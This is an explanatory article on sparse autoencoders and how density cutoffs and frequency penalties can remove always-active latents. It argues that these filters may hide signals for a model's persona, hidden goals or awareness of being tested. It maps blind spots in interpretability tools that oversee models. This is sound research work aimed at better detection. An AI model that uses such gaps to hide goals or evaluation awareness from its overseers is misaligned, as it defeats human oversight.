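# What interpretability pipelines lose by filtering out always-active signals

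## What is an always-active signal?

Interpretability researchers try to explain a language model's behaviour by studying its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it produces text. An always-active signal is a pattern in those activations that is present on nearly all of the text under study. Researchers often drop these signals before looking closely at anything else, because they appear in every list of active signals whatever the text is about. Some track grammar or position, and many have no obvious meaning. But the dropped signals could include ones that matter for safety, such as the persona a model has adopted, an objective it learned in training, or a representation that the current conversation is a test. Few experiments have directly tested whether they do, partly because "always active" can mean several different things, and different tools lose different kinds of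 signal.

### The residual stream and its directions

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are networks built as a stack of layers. At each token position, a transformer carries one vector from the bottom of the stack to the top. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues called this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). It begins as an encoding of the token. Each layer reads from it through a linear map, computes something, and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original encoding and everything the earlier layers have added. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

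A signal can last across layers because what a layer adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Attention, the part of a layer that moves information between positions, can also copy the signal from the stream at one token into the stream at a later one. A fact from the first line of a conversation can therefore be present in the vectors of much later tokens.

Much interpretability work assumes that a model represents a property of the text as a direction in its activation space, and that the property is more strongly present the further the activation vector extends along that direction. Single neurons make poorer units because one neuron can respond to several unrelated properties. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) found a neuron in a small model that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and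 Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. Overlapping directions interfere, so this works only if few features are active at a time. The theory therefore includes an expectation that real features are rarely active, even before researchers set a cutoff.

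### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns such directions from a large sample of activation vectors. Its encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a longer list of numbers $f$, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds $x$ from that list. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used,

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d .$$

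ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_d$ is a direction of length one, and the matching entry $f_i$ is how much of that direction the decoder adds. A latent is a direction together with its activation, and it fires on a token when $f_i$ is above zero. A feature is the thing in the model that a latent should capture, though the match is often imperfect.

The encoder bias $b_e$ sets how easily each latent fires. The decoder bias $b_d$ is a fixed vector, the same for every input, which the SAE subtracts from each activation on the way in and adds back on the way out. Training adjusts all of these weights to minimise

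$$\mathcal{L} = \text{average of } \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1 ,$$

where the first term measures reconstruction error and the second, the L1 penalty, charges for every unit of latent activation. Later designs enforce sparsity in other ways. A TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ largest latent values at each token and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent and zeroes any value that falls below it. None of these schemes charges anything for the decoder bias.

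### Density

The standard measure of how often a latent fires is its density: the fraction of tokens in a stated reference corpus on which its activation is above zero. For latent $i$ and a corpus $D$ of $N$ tokens,

$$\rho_i(D) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f_i(x_t) > 0\big],$$

where the bracketed term counts 1 if the latent fires on token $t$ and 0 if it does not. Practice varies in the details. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026), for instance, counts firing only at the last token of each of its text samples and sets the threshold at one millionth instead of zero.

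Densities are low by construction, because the densities of all latents in an SAE add up to the average number active per token. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) trained SAEs with 16,384 latents and a budget of 20 active per token, which puts the mean density at about 0.12%. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) gives median densities between 0.24% and 1.10% for three kinds of SAE with 32 active latents per token. A latent that fires on one token in ten is therefore an outlier, and a latent is usually called dense if its density is above 10%. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) use that threshold in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, and they think many such latents reflect something real in the model.

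### Frequency, persistence and constancy

Density is a count of firings. It doesn't reflect their order or strength, so signals that behave very differently can have the same density.

Position in the text is one example of an always-active signal. Sun and colleagues measured how far the residual stream extends along each dense latent's direction, over 5,000 stretches of text, and compared that with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break and the start of the input. For some latents the two were clearly correlated. They reason that position is relevant to every prediction (predicting a full stop, for instance, requires information about how far into the sentence the model is), so the model may keep this information in a consistent direction at every token. Such a signal is present everywhere and carries information through changes in its strength as the text goes on.

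A signal can also be frequent and short-lived. Sun and colleagues found dense latents in early layers whose firing roughly follows whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb. Such a latent switches on and off every few words in ordinary English prose.

Persistence is how long a latent stays active over consecutive tokens, so a latent can be persistent even if it rarely fires overall. Bricken and colleagues described a latent for Arabic script in a model whose training data was only 0.13% Arabic tokens. Arabic tokens made up 81% of those on which the latent fired, so its density was at most roughly 0.16%. Yet it was active on every token of one short Arabic passage, and would seem always active to someone reading only that passage.

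Luo and colleagues put a number on this. Let $p_j$ be the extent of the residual stream along the direction of latent $j$. After the latent fires, $p_j$ is above its average, and the persistence at a lag of $\tau$ tokens is the share of that rise which remains:

$$R_j(\tau) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\,p_j \text{ at } t+\tau \mid j \text{ fires at } t\,] - \mathbb{E}[p_j]}{\mathbb{E}[\,p_j \text{ at } t \mid j \text{ fires at } t\,] - \mathbb{E}[p_j]} .$$

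A persistence value of 1 means the signal keeps its full rise above its average, and 0 means it has fallen back to that average. In two fairly small models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, persistence decayed more slowly in natural documents than in sequences stitched together from sentences of unrelated documents, so some of the persistence comes from the document as a whole and not just from neighbouring words. A standard SAE encodes each token separately, so a single latent activation doesn't show whether it is part of a long run or a one-off.

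Constant strength is a stricter condition than either. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) found layers in which a few dimensions of the activation vector take a large and almost identical value on every token, whatever the input. They measure this effect by dividing the size of the average activation by the size of the typical variation around it. The ratio is below 1 for GPT-2, an early language model, and about 15 for AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. The most extreme cases in their survey come from biology and vision, so this finding illustrates constancy more than it describes the typical language model.

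A signal can be much the same in every document but absent from nearly every token, so "constant" can mean constant across documents or across tokens. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) studies massive activations, unusually large values that can be mostly independent of the input but occur at only a few token positions. In Llama-3.1-8B, they occur mainly at the first token of a text. A single direction accounts for 97% of the variance in the activations when that position is included, and 3% when it is excluded.

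### Where a constant signal goes

Suppose that a direction $v$ is present with the same strength $c$ on every token, so that each activation is $x_t = y_t + c\,v$, where $y_t$ is everything else. Take any SAE that does a reasonable job of rebuilding $y_t$, and change one thing: replace its decoder bias $b_d$ with $b_d + c\,v$. The encoder now receives

$$x_t - (b_d + c\,v) = y_t - b_d ,$$

which is exactly what it received before, so every latent takes the same value as before. The decoder adds $c\,v$ back at the end, and its output is $\hat{y}_t + c\,v$. The reconstruction error has not changed and neither has the sparsity. The SAE reproduces $v$ perfectly on every token without a latent for it.

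The alternative is a latent that fires with strength $c$ on every token. An L1 penalty would add $\lambda c$ to the loss on each token, and in a TopK SAE the latent would permanently occupy one of the $k$ places. The bias can represent the same signal without adding to the penalty or using a place. A researcher who lists the latents active on a transcript will then not find $v$, even after removing the frequency cutoff, because $v$ is in the bias, summed with everything else the inputs have in common.

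The bias does not always absorb the average activation during training. Simon and colleagues split the input to each latent, before ReLU, into a fixed part that comes from the average activation and a part that varies with the token. If the bias starts at zero and the average is large, the fixed part dominates, so some latents fire on every token and others never fire, and the bias absorbs the average only slowly. A constant component can therefore also appear as a handful of always-on latents that carry no information about the input, which is one good reason for filtering. Other researchers subtract the average activation before training. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of an image model, does this and states that the SAE therefore learns variation around the average and not the offset that all examples share.

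If a nearly constant signal has strength $c$ on 95% of tokens and zero on the other 5%, a latent that represents it directly incurs the L1 penalty on 95% of tokens. The penalty is lower if the SAE puts $c\,v$ into the bias and uses a latent pointing the opposite way to cancel it on the remaining 5%. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) worked out the general case for an idealised SAE and data that vary along one dimension. When the penalty is small, the best bias is the median of the data. If more than half of the data sit at one extreme value, a single latent is enough. Otherwise, the optimum is a pair of latents pointing in opposite directions.

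Although real SAEs are messier than Dorrell's, the density of a latent is clearly a poor guide to how widespread the underlying signal is. A signal that is on at full strength most of the time may appear only as a fairly rare latent that fires when the signal is absent. A signal that is present everywhere but varies in strength may appear as two latents, neither of which fires on more than half of the tokens.

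### Density depends on the corpus

Density also changes with the text on which researchers measure it. The following example is invented. A latent fires on 92% of the tokens in Assistant turns, the parts of a chat that the model writes, and on 0.4% of all other tokens. If Assistant tokens make up a share $q$ of the reference corpus, the density of the latent is

$$\rho = 0.92\,q + 0.004\,(1 - q).$$

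In a corpus of mostly web text, with 2% Assistant tokens, that comes to about 2.2%. In chat data that is half Assistant tokens, it is about 46%. The table shows whether each of three cutoffs would filter out this hypothetical latent. *ContextBench* (2025) used the middle cutoff, 2%, to avoid always-on latents.

| Share of Assistant tokens | Density | 10% cutoff | 2% cutoff | 1% cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
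| 0.5% | 0.9% | keeps it | keeps it | keeps it |
| 2% | 2.2% | keeps it | drops it | drops it |
| 10% | 9.6% | keeps it | drops it | drops it |
| 50% | 46% | drops it | drops it | drops it |

The latent and the model are the same in every row. Only the text differs.

Reference corpora vary about this much in practice. Sun and colleagues computed densities for some of their SAEs on C4, a collection of web pages. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) describes SAEs trained on an even mixture of general text and chat-formatted prompts with the model's own replies. The same 2% cutoff can select different features in each of these settings, so a density means little unless the corpus is also reported.

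Dorrell found a real case of the same shift in an SAE trained on GPT-2's activations over English-language web text. One latent fired sparsely on that text, on French loan words, but fired widely when Dorrell ran the same SAE on French Wikipedia. Whether a direction is constant also depends on the dataset. A direction that never varies across a dataset of only test transcripts will vary once the dataset includes ordinary conversations, and only then does SAE training favor giving it a latent.

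Frequency filters exist because many of the signals that fire often are uninteresting. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes many SAE features as "boring", concerned with syntax or the choice of particular tokens, whereas the features the interpretability team looks for in worrying transcripts often describe general propensities, such as evaluation awareness (the model's representation that it is being tested). A model might represent such things only at the few tokens where they affect its next word, in which case a frequency filter would do no harm. But which character the model is playing, what it is trying to achieve and whether the conversation is a test are facts about the whole situation, so a signal that describes them is present throughout the text. Measured on text from that situation, the signal will look as common as punctuation features, and a cutoff meant to remove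 those will remove it too.

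## Where do pipelines filter by frequency, and why?

Researchers filter out frequent signals at several stages. They can penalise frequent latents while training an SAE, exclude them when choosing latents for an experiment, or screen them out when labelling latents for a reader. The stage determines what a later user can recover. A user can repeat an analysis without a cutoff that was applied after training, but has to train a new SAE if a penalty kept a latent from forming.

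### Choosing latents for an experiment

An SAE can have tens of thousands of latents at a single layer, and most experiments need only a few. Researchers usually score every latent on how well it separates two kinds of text and keep the highest-scoring ones. Many then add a frequency cutoff. Two papers from 2024 are early examples.

In a study of why models make up facts, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for latents that separate entities a model can recall facts about from entities it can't. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. For each latent $j$ they computed

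$$s_j = f_j^{\text{unknown}} - f_j^{\text{known}},$$

where each $f_j$ is the fraction of entities in that group on whose last token the latent fired. (Reversing the sign gives the score for detecting known entities.) They computed the score for each of the four types of entity and ranked latents by the lowest of the four, so a latent had to work for all of them. They also excluded every latent that fired on more than 2% of random tokens from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. Their stated aim was to ensure that the latents were specific to entities.

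A latent that fires everywhere would score zero in this ranking even without the cutoff, because it fires on every known and every unknown entity. The cutoff only affects latents that separate the two groups but also fire often on other text. For example, a hypothetical latent that fires on 90% of unknown entities, 10% of known ones and 5% of ordinary tokens would score 0.8, but the cutoff would remove it. It might be a noisy entity detector, or something broader, such as a representation of the model's uncertainty about whatever it is discussing. Ferrando and colleagues were studying entities, so they had good reason to leave out the broader signal, but the excluded latent could be interesting in a study of the model's overall state.

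Their later experiments support using the latents they kept. Adding the direction of the top "unknown" latent to the residual stream, a technique called steering, made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. But they compared it with ten random latents, not with the latents the cutoff had excluded, so the result doesn't test the 2% figure.

The other early example concerns unlearning, the attempt to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to remove biological knowledge relevant to weapons from two small Gemma models. They measured each latent's density on a "forget" set of text about the dangerous subject and on a "retain" set of Wikipedia text. They discarded latents whose density on the retain set was above a threshold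 (they give 1% as an example), then sorted the rest by density on the forget set and took the top few. Whenever one of these latents fired, they replaced its value with a fixed negative number.

The way the intervention works justifies a cutoff here. If a latent with direction $d_i$ fires at strength $f_i$ and the researcher sets it to $-c$, the residual stream moves by $-(f_i + c)\,d_i$. This happens on every token where the latent fires, whatever the text is about. Ten latents at the 1% limit would alter at most 10% of ordinary tokens, while one latent with a density of 40% would alter 40% of them. The alterations also have to be large. On one question that Farrell and colleagues examined, setting the latent to zero changed nothing, and the model switched firmly to a wrong answer only when the latent was set to around −18. The latent's highest natural value was about 11.

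Farrell and colleagues measured the side effects on unrelated exam questions and on 50,000 tokens of web text. Intervening on 10 latents damaged the model's predictions on web text less than intervening on 20 or 50. The side effects were similar to or larger than those of an existing method that fine-tunes the model. These comparisons varied the number of latents and the strength of the intervention. They show that side effects are a concern, but not that 1% is the right threshold.

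Later work has reused both approaches. *ContextBench* used the same 2% figure a year after Ferrando and colleagues. SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs, turned Farrell and colleagues' unlearning set-up into one of its evaluations, as Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues of Google DeepMind mention in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025).

*SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues, 2025) keeps the two sets of text but drops the fixed threshold. It scores each latent by the ratio of its importance on the forget set to its importance on the retain set, where importance is based on the average squared activation. For the biology task, it considers only the top 5% of latents by this ratio. A hypothetical latent that fires on 3% of ordinary tokens and 60% of dangerous ones would fail a 1% cutoff. But if it fired equally strongly on both, its ratio would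 be 20, which could easily put it in the top 5%.

Their method also uses frequency to decide when to intervene. For each new text, it computes the share of tokens on which any of the chosen latents fires, and it intervenes only if that share is higher than in 95% of the retain texts. A latent that stays active through a whole document therefore counts towards a detection. With this method, the model answered 29.64% of the dangerous biology questions correctly, compared with 59.22% with the method of Farrell and colleagues. It kept about 99% of its accuracy on unrelated questions in both cases. The selection rule and the document-level check both changed, so the improvement can't be credited to the selection rule alone.

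Some filters remove a fixed number of the densest neurons instead of all those above a density threshold. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) grouped the contexts in which a single neuron fires. They recorded what the other neurons did in each context, set the eight densest neurons in the layer to zero, and ran k-means, a standard method that groups points by distance. They give no reason for removing those eight in their description of the procedure, but a likely one is that a neuron with large, changing values in every context can dominate the distances. A neuron with the same value in every context adds nothing to the distance between any two of them. Removing the densest neurons therefore changes the grouping only by removing their variation, which is also the only part of their activity that could carry information about the context.

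### Labels and displays

Filters at the labelling stage tend to be based on meaning. *Model Directions, Not Words* (Zheng, Beltran-Velez et al., 2025) finds topics in collections of documents by counting SAE latents instead of words. A language model first removes latents that look spurious or irrelevant to topics, such as low-level grammatical ones. This will remove many frequent latents even though the filter doesn't use frequency, because grammar is present in all text.

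One version of their method also reduces the weight of common latents. It sorts documents into clusters and weights latent $i$ in cluster $k$ in proportion to

$$\text{tf}_{k,i}\,\log\!\left(1 + \frac{A}{\text{tf}_i}\right),$$

where $\text{tf}_{k,i}$ is the count of the latent in that cluster, $\text{tf}_i$ is its count in all clusters together, and $A$ is the average total count per cluster. Consider a latent so common that $\text{tf}_i$ is far larger than $A$. The logarithm is then close to $A/\text{tf}_i$, so the weight is about $A$ times the share of the latent's firings that fall in cluster $k$. If the firings are spread evenly over 50 clusters, the weight is $A/50$ in each. If they all fall in one cluster, the weight there is $A$. A very common latent can thus keep a high weight as long as it is common in some documents and not in others, whereas a fixed cutoff would drop it either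 way.

Zheng and colleagues tried this version without the initial screening, but their tuning procedure consistently selected the screened version. This test favours filtering when the goal is to describe topics.

Researchers may also keep only the latents or neurons that match what they are looking for. When Shabalin and Piotrowski traced how a model came to express distress, they used a language model to narrow the candidate neurons to those recognisably connected to apology or distress. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who commented on the DeepMind post, thinks that having people include or exclude latents based on what they think the latents mean is a fair test of interpretability. Such choices are open to inspection, unlike a density threshold, but they depend on accurate labels, and a label based on short excerpts could easily miss a property of the whole conversation.

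### Penalising frequency during training

Smith and colleagues describe a way to discourage frequent latents during training, in a part of their post titled "Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs". The usual penalty for a JumpReLU SAE charges a fixed amount $\lambda$ for each latent active on a token. Averaged over a batch of tokens, it comes to

$$\lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} \hat\omega_i ,$$

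where $M$ is the number of latents and $\hat\omega_i$ is the density of latent $i$ in the batch. Only the sum matters. A hundred latents that each fire on 1% of tokens cost $\lambda$, and so do two latents that each fire on 50%. If frequent latents help reconstruction, this penalty gives the SAE no reason to avoid them. The new penalty is

$$\lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} \hat\omega_i\left(1 + \frac{\hat\omega_i}{\omega_0}\right),$$

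where $\omega_0$ is a density that the researcher chooses. The added term is negligible for latents far below $\omega_0$ and dominates for latents far above it. With $\omega_0 = 0.1$, the hundred rare latents cost $1.1\lambda$ and the two frequent ones cost $6\lambda$. With $\omega_0 = 0.01$, the figures are $2\lambda$ and $51\lambda$.

The team also considered a simpler penalty on the square of the density alone. They rejected it because it penalizes very rare latents too lightly, so the densities cluster around the average.

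They trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, setting $\omega_0$ to 0.1 or 0.01. At a given number of active latents, reconstruction was slightly worse than with the usual penalty but compared well with TopK SAEs and Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly. Most latents with densities above 10% disappeared. The rest of the density distribution hardly changed, particularly with $\omega_0 = 0.1$.

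The training text was instruction data, so the penalty depended on each latent's density in chats. The invented latent from the previous section, which fires on 92% of Assistant tokens, has a density of 46% when Assistant tokens make up half the text. With $\omega_0 = 0.1$, its new penalty is 5.6 times the old one. On web text with 2% Assistant tokens, it would be only 1.2 times the old one. Training on chats helps an SAE learn signals specific to chats, but this penalty discourages it from learning those that are present throughout.

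### Scoring interpretability by frequency

The team used an automated test to judge whether the remaining latents were easier to understand. A language model reads sequences on which a latent fires and others on which it doesn't, and writes an explanation. It then uses the explanation to estimate how strongly the latent fires on new sequences. The latent's score $s_i$ is the rank correlation between the estimates and the true values.

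Researchers normally average these scores over all latents equally. Smith and colleagues argue for weighting each latent by its density $\omega_i$ as well:

$$\text{equal} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i s_i, \qquad \text{weighted} = \frac{\sum_i \omega_i s_i}{\sum_i \omega_i}.$$

They argue that someone who looks at the latents active on a typical text should be able to understand most of them. They describe an extreme SAE in which most latents each detect one specific pair of words, while a small group of meaningless latents does all the reconstruction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 97,000 latents detect word pairs and score 1, and 3,000 do the reconstruction and score 0. The unweighted average is 0.97. If one word-pair latent and all 3,000 reconstruction latents fire on a typical token, the average weighted by how often latents fire is about 0.0003, which much better describes what a reader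 would see.

With equal weights, the results showed no clear pattern. With density weights, SAEs trained with the new penalty tended to score better than ordinary JumpReLU SAEs, although Gated SAEs seemed best when few latents were active. In all the SAEs, latents that fired more often tended to score lower, but even the SAEs trained with the new penalty kept some latents that were both frequent and interpretable. The average score of these SAEs also rose as more latents became active beyond a certain point, and the team had no good explanation for this.

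The lower scores are evidence that frequent latents are hard to interpret, but the test is also badly suited to them because it uses rank correlation. If a latent is equally active in every sequence, there is no order to predict, and if it varies only slightly, the score depends on ranking tiny differences. An explanation such as "active whenever the conversation is a test" could be correct and still get no credit on a corpus containing only tests. Weighting by density gives these latents more influence on the average, so an SAE can score higher without them.

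### Does the penalty split real features?

A reader of the post objected that the frequent latents might belong to dense subspaces, groups of directions that the model uses together on much of its text. Such latents would fire often and seem hard to interpret individually. A penalty that broke them into rarer latents could improve the interpretability scores while moving the SAE further from the model's own features. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) gives this some support. It found that the subspace of frequent latents stays much the same across training runs, while the individual latents change. The reader also saw no principled reason to penalise the spread of densities as well as their average. The usual sparsity penalty is at least related to how briefly one can describe the activations.

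One reply from the team conceded that something pathological of this kind was quite plausible, and said the team was offering the idea for others to try, not claiming it was better. Another defended improvised training methods in general, saying they have a long record of working well in machine learning, provided that the evaluation measures what people care about. The reader accepted this but doubted that automated interpretability scores measure that. The disagreement is therefore about the scores, since nobody in the exchange claimed to know what the frequent latents represent.

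Under this formula, an SAE can lower its penalty by splitting a dense latent into sparser ones. Suppose a latent fires on a share $\omega$ of tokens, and the SAE replaces it with $m$ latents that point in the same direction but each cover a different $m$-th of those tokens. If the encoder can tell the groups of tokens apart, reconstruction is unchanged. The old penalty is also unchanged, because the densities still add up to $\omega$, but the added term falls from $\omega^2/\omega_0$ to $\omega^2/(m\,\omega_0)$. With $\omega_0 = 0.1$, splitting a latent with 50% density into ten with 5% each cuts the total penalty from $3\lambda$ to $0.75\lambda$. All ten pass a 10% cutoff, and if the original latent represented a persona, they might look like unrelated details of style.

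The post lists splitting among its authors' doubts. They also say that some frequent latents may be meaningful and others not, in which case penalizing frequency alone is too blunt. They had not evaluated the new SAEs extensively on practical tasks such as steering or probing.

Later that year, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) nevertheless used a version of the penalty in *Gemma Scope 2*, a widely available set of SAEs for the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Their main penalty pushes the number of active latents towards a target, and a secondary one acts on frequent latents. They report that an aggressive version of the secondary penalty removed every latent with a density above 10%, and that more frequent latents were slightly less interpretable. They suggest using the SAEs to check, among other things, whether a model is pursuing hidden goals.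 If a hidden goal produced a signal on most tokens, the secondary penalty would discourage the SAE from representing that signal with a single latent.

Shabalin and Piotrowski give a different reason to be cautious about preferring rare features. They studied transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to reproduce what one part of a layer computes, including some from *Gemma Scope 2*. In one transcoder for Gemma 3 4B, features that closely match a single neuron of the model made up 8.9% of the dictionary but 63.8% of all firings. These features also accounted for nearly all of the match between the transcoder and the real layer in how the output responds to small changes in the input. The paper's figures imply that their average density is roughly 0.13%, far below any of the cutoffs above, so the result is not direct evidence about dense latents. It does show that a dictionary's more frequent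 features can be the ones most faithful to the model.

### Which filters have researchers tested?

The table lists the rules and the grounds for each.

| Work | Stage | Rule | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrando and colleagues | Selection | Drop latents above 2% on Pile tokens | Argued from specificity |
| Farrell and colleagues | Selection | Drop latents above about 1% on Wikipedia text | Side effects measured for the whole method |
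| *ContextBench* | Selection | Drop latents above 2% | Argued: avoids always-on latents |
| Muhamed and colleagues | Selection | Keep the top 5% by forget-to-retain ratio | Tested together with a document-level check |
| Shabalin and Piotrowski | Clustering | Set the eight densest neurons to zero | No reason given |
| Zheng and colleagues | Labelling | Drop grammatical and irrelevant latents | Tested for finding topics |
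| Smith and colleagues | Training | Penalty that grows with the square of density | Tested on reconstruction and interpretability |
| McDougall and colleagues | Training | Secondary penalty on frequent latents | Effect on density measured |

Zheng et al. and Smith et al. provide the clearest comparisons with and without a filter. There are sensible motives for the 1% and 2% cutoffs, but the exact figures look like conventions. None of the tests in the table measured whether a filtered set of latents could still reveal a persona, a trained objective or a belief about being tested.

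The DeepMind post includes a safety task, detecting harmful requests from a model's activations, but even this would be a weak test of a frequency filter. A probe worked about as well at the token that closes the user's turn as over the whole prompt, and the team suspects that the model gathers the relevant information there. A signal concentrated at one token per message would appear too rarely for any of these cutoffs to remove it.

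### The precedent of stop words

Text search has long used a similar filter. Many search systems remove stop words, which are very common words such as "the", "of" and "to", before matching documents to a query. These words appear in almost every document, so they do little to distinguish a text about whales from one about taxes. Removing them shrinks the index and improves the matches.

The same words are useful for working out who wrote a text. In the 1960s, the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace studied the Federalist Papers, political essays from the 1780s, some of which were disputed between Alexander Hamilton and James Madison. They relied largely on common words whose rates depend little on the subject. Hamilton used "upon" far more often than Madison did. If they had first deleted the common words, as a search engine might, they would have lost their best evidence.

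A model's persona is more like an author than a topic. Zheng and colleagues may be right to drop grammatical latents when looking for topics, but the same step could be a mistake when looking for a persona. The comparison shows only that a filter's success on one task is weak evidence that it is safe for another, not that dense latents carry information about personas.

Both men used "the" constantly, so the evidence lies in how often each common word appears rather than whether it appears. Similarly, a latent that fires on 30% of tokens under one persona and 45% under another is dense under both, and only the difference between the rates is informative. Mosteller and Wallace could interpret such differences because they had other essays known to be by each man. A researcher who keeps the dense latents will likewise need text produced under a different persona for comparison.

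## Are dense SAE latents real signals or training artefacts?

If dense latents are by-products of SAE training, a frequency filter loses nothing by dropping them. Many researchers used to assume they were by-products, and Anthropic's interpretability team has written that it often took such latents for noise or background activation. In 2025, Sun and colleagues tested this assumption, mostly on SAEs for the small open model Gemma 2 2B. They found that the model's activations contain directions that are active on much of the text, and they worked out what some of them do. But researchers studying other SAEs have since found dense latents with absurd labels, and at least one SAE with so many dense latents that something probably went wrong in training.

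### Retraining without the dense directions

Sun and colleagues trained a TopK SAE on the residual stream at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the model's last layer, using a billion tokens of web text. They took the subspace spanned by its dense latents, which means every vector one can make by adding their directions together in any proportions, and deleted that part of every activation. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular vectors of length one that span the subspace, this turns each activation $x$ into

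$$x' = x - QQ^{\top}x .$$

They then trained an SAE from scratch on the altered activations. As a control, they trained another on activations from which they had deleted the subspace of an equal number of non-dense latents. They did this with dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

At both sizes, the SAE trained without the dense subspace learned almost no dense latents, while the control SAE still learned many. If the training procedure itself created dense latents, the same procedure should have created them again from the remaining directions. The result suggests that an SAE learns dense latents when the activations contain dense signals. Longer training doesn't remove these latents, and their number stayed stable after about the first 100,000 steps.

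However, the control matched the number of latents deleted, but probably not the amount of variation removed. *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, a workshop paper that preceded this study, found that dense latents align with the directions along which the residual stream varies most. Deleting them therefore removes more variation than deleting the same number of ordinary latents, which could explain part of the effect. The experiment also shows only that the dense directions are in the activations before SAE training begins, not that the model uses them.

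### Antipodal pairs

Most dense latents come in pairs that point in opposite directions. The reason is that a latent can't take a negative value. If a signal moves both ways along an axis $v$, with strength $z_t$ at token $t$, one latent can represent only half of its range. The SAE needs two:

$$f^{+}_t = \max(z_t, 0), \qquad f^{-}_t = \max(-z_t, 0), \qquad z_t\,v = f^{+}_t\,v + f^{-}_t\,(-v).$$

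To measure how common this is, Sun and colleagues gave each latent $i$ an antipodality score,

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \mathrm{sim}\big(e_i, e_j\big)\cdot \mathrm{sim}\big(d_i, d_j\big),$$

where $e_i$ is the direction the encoder reads for latent $i$, $d_i$ is the direction the decoder writes, and sim is cosine similarity, which runs from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite ones. A latent with an exact opposite scores $(-1)\times(-1) = 1$. Two copies of the same latent would also score 1, so the team checked the two similarities separately. Scores came close to 1 only when both similarities were close to −1.

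The score rises strongly with density, and most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens score above 0.9. The same pattern appeared in TopK SAEs for GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B and in a JumpReLU SAE at an earlier layer of Gemma. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that the two members of a pair never fire on the same token.

This means a frequency cutoff removes more information than it seems to. Suppose a signal is positive enough to fire one latent on 45% of tokens and negative enough to fire its partner on 40%. A 10% cutoff drops both, so no remaining latent shows whether the signal was high, low or changing. If the latents instead fire on 70% and 4% of tokens, the cutoff keeps only the rarer one. That latent marks exceptions, and a reader could easily mislabel it without seeing the latent for the usual state.

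The SAE may also store part of the same signal in its decoder bias. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that dense latents are unusually similar in direction to the bias, and Sun and colleagues found a group of such latents when they compared latents with biases across all layers. One possible explanation is that the signal is always on but varies in strength, and the SAE stores its typical value in the bias and the variation around that value in a pair of latents, as in Dorrell's idealised SAE. If so, a researcher who drops the pair and doesn't look at the bias would lose both the typical value and the variation.

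### Six kinds of dense latent

Sun and colleagues studied what dense latents represent using Gemma Scope, a public set of JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2. They used the SAEs with about 16,000 latents at every layer of the 2B model. They designed an automated test for each of six classes and chose cutoffs that seemed reasonable.

| Class | What the test measures | Cutoff | Where the class appears |
|---|---|---|---|
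| Position | Rank correlation with distance from the last full stop, last line break or start of the text | Above 0.4, ignoring sign | Sentence and paragraph position mostly before layer 10; position in the whole text at all depths |
| Meaningful-word | How well the token's part of speech predicts firing (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Above 0.75 | Early layers |
| Context-binding | Share of changes under steering that go the intended way | Above 0.75 | Mostly middle layers |
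| Nullspace | Share of the encoder direction lying where the output step has least effect | Above 0.2 | Mostly the last layers |
| Alphabet | Share of the 100 most promoted or suppressed tokens with the same first character | At least 90% | Dense only at the last layer |
| Principal component | Cosine similarity to the direction of greatest variation | Above 0.75 | Usually one antipodal pair |

The position latents show why a test of this kind needs a follow-up. A latent that tracks distance from the last line break might be responding only to line breaks, not to paragraphs. When the team added extra line breaks for formatting, a paragraph-tracking latent did not respond to them, so it seems to follow real paragraphs. However, latents that track sentences are hard to tell apart from those that track paragraphs, because most paragraph breaks come straight after a full stop.

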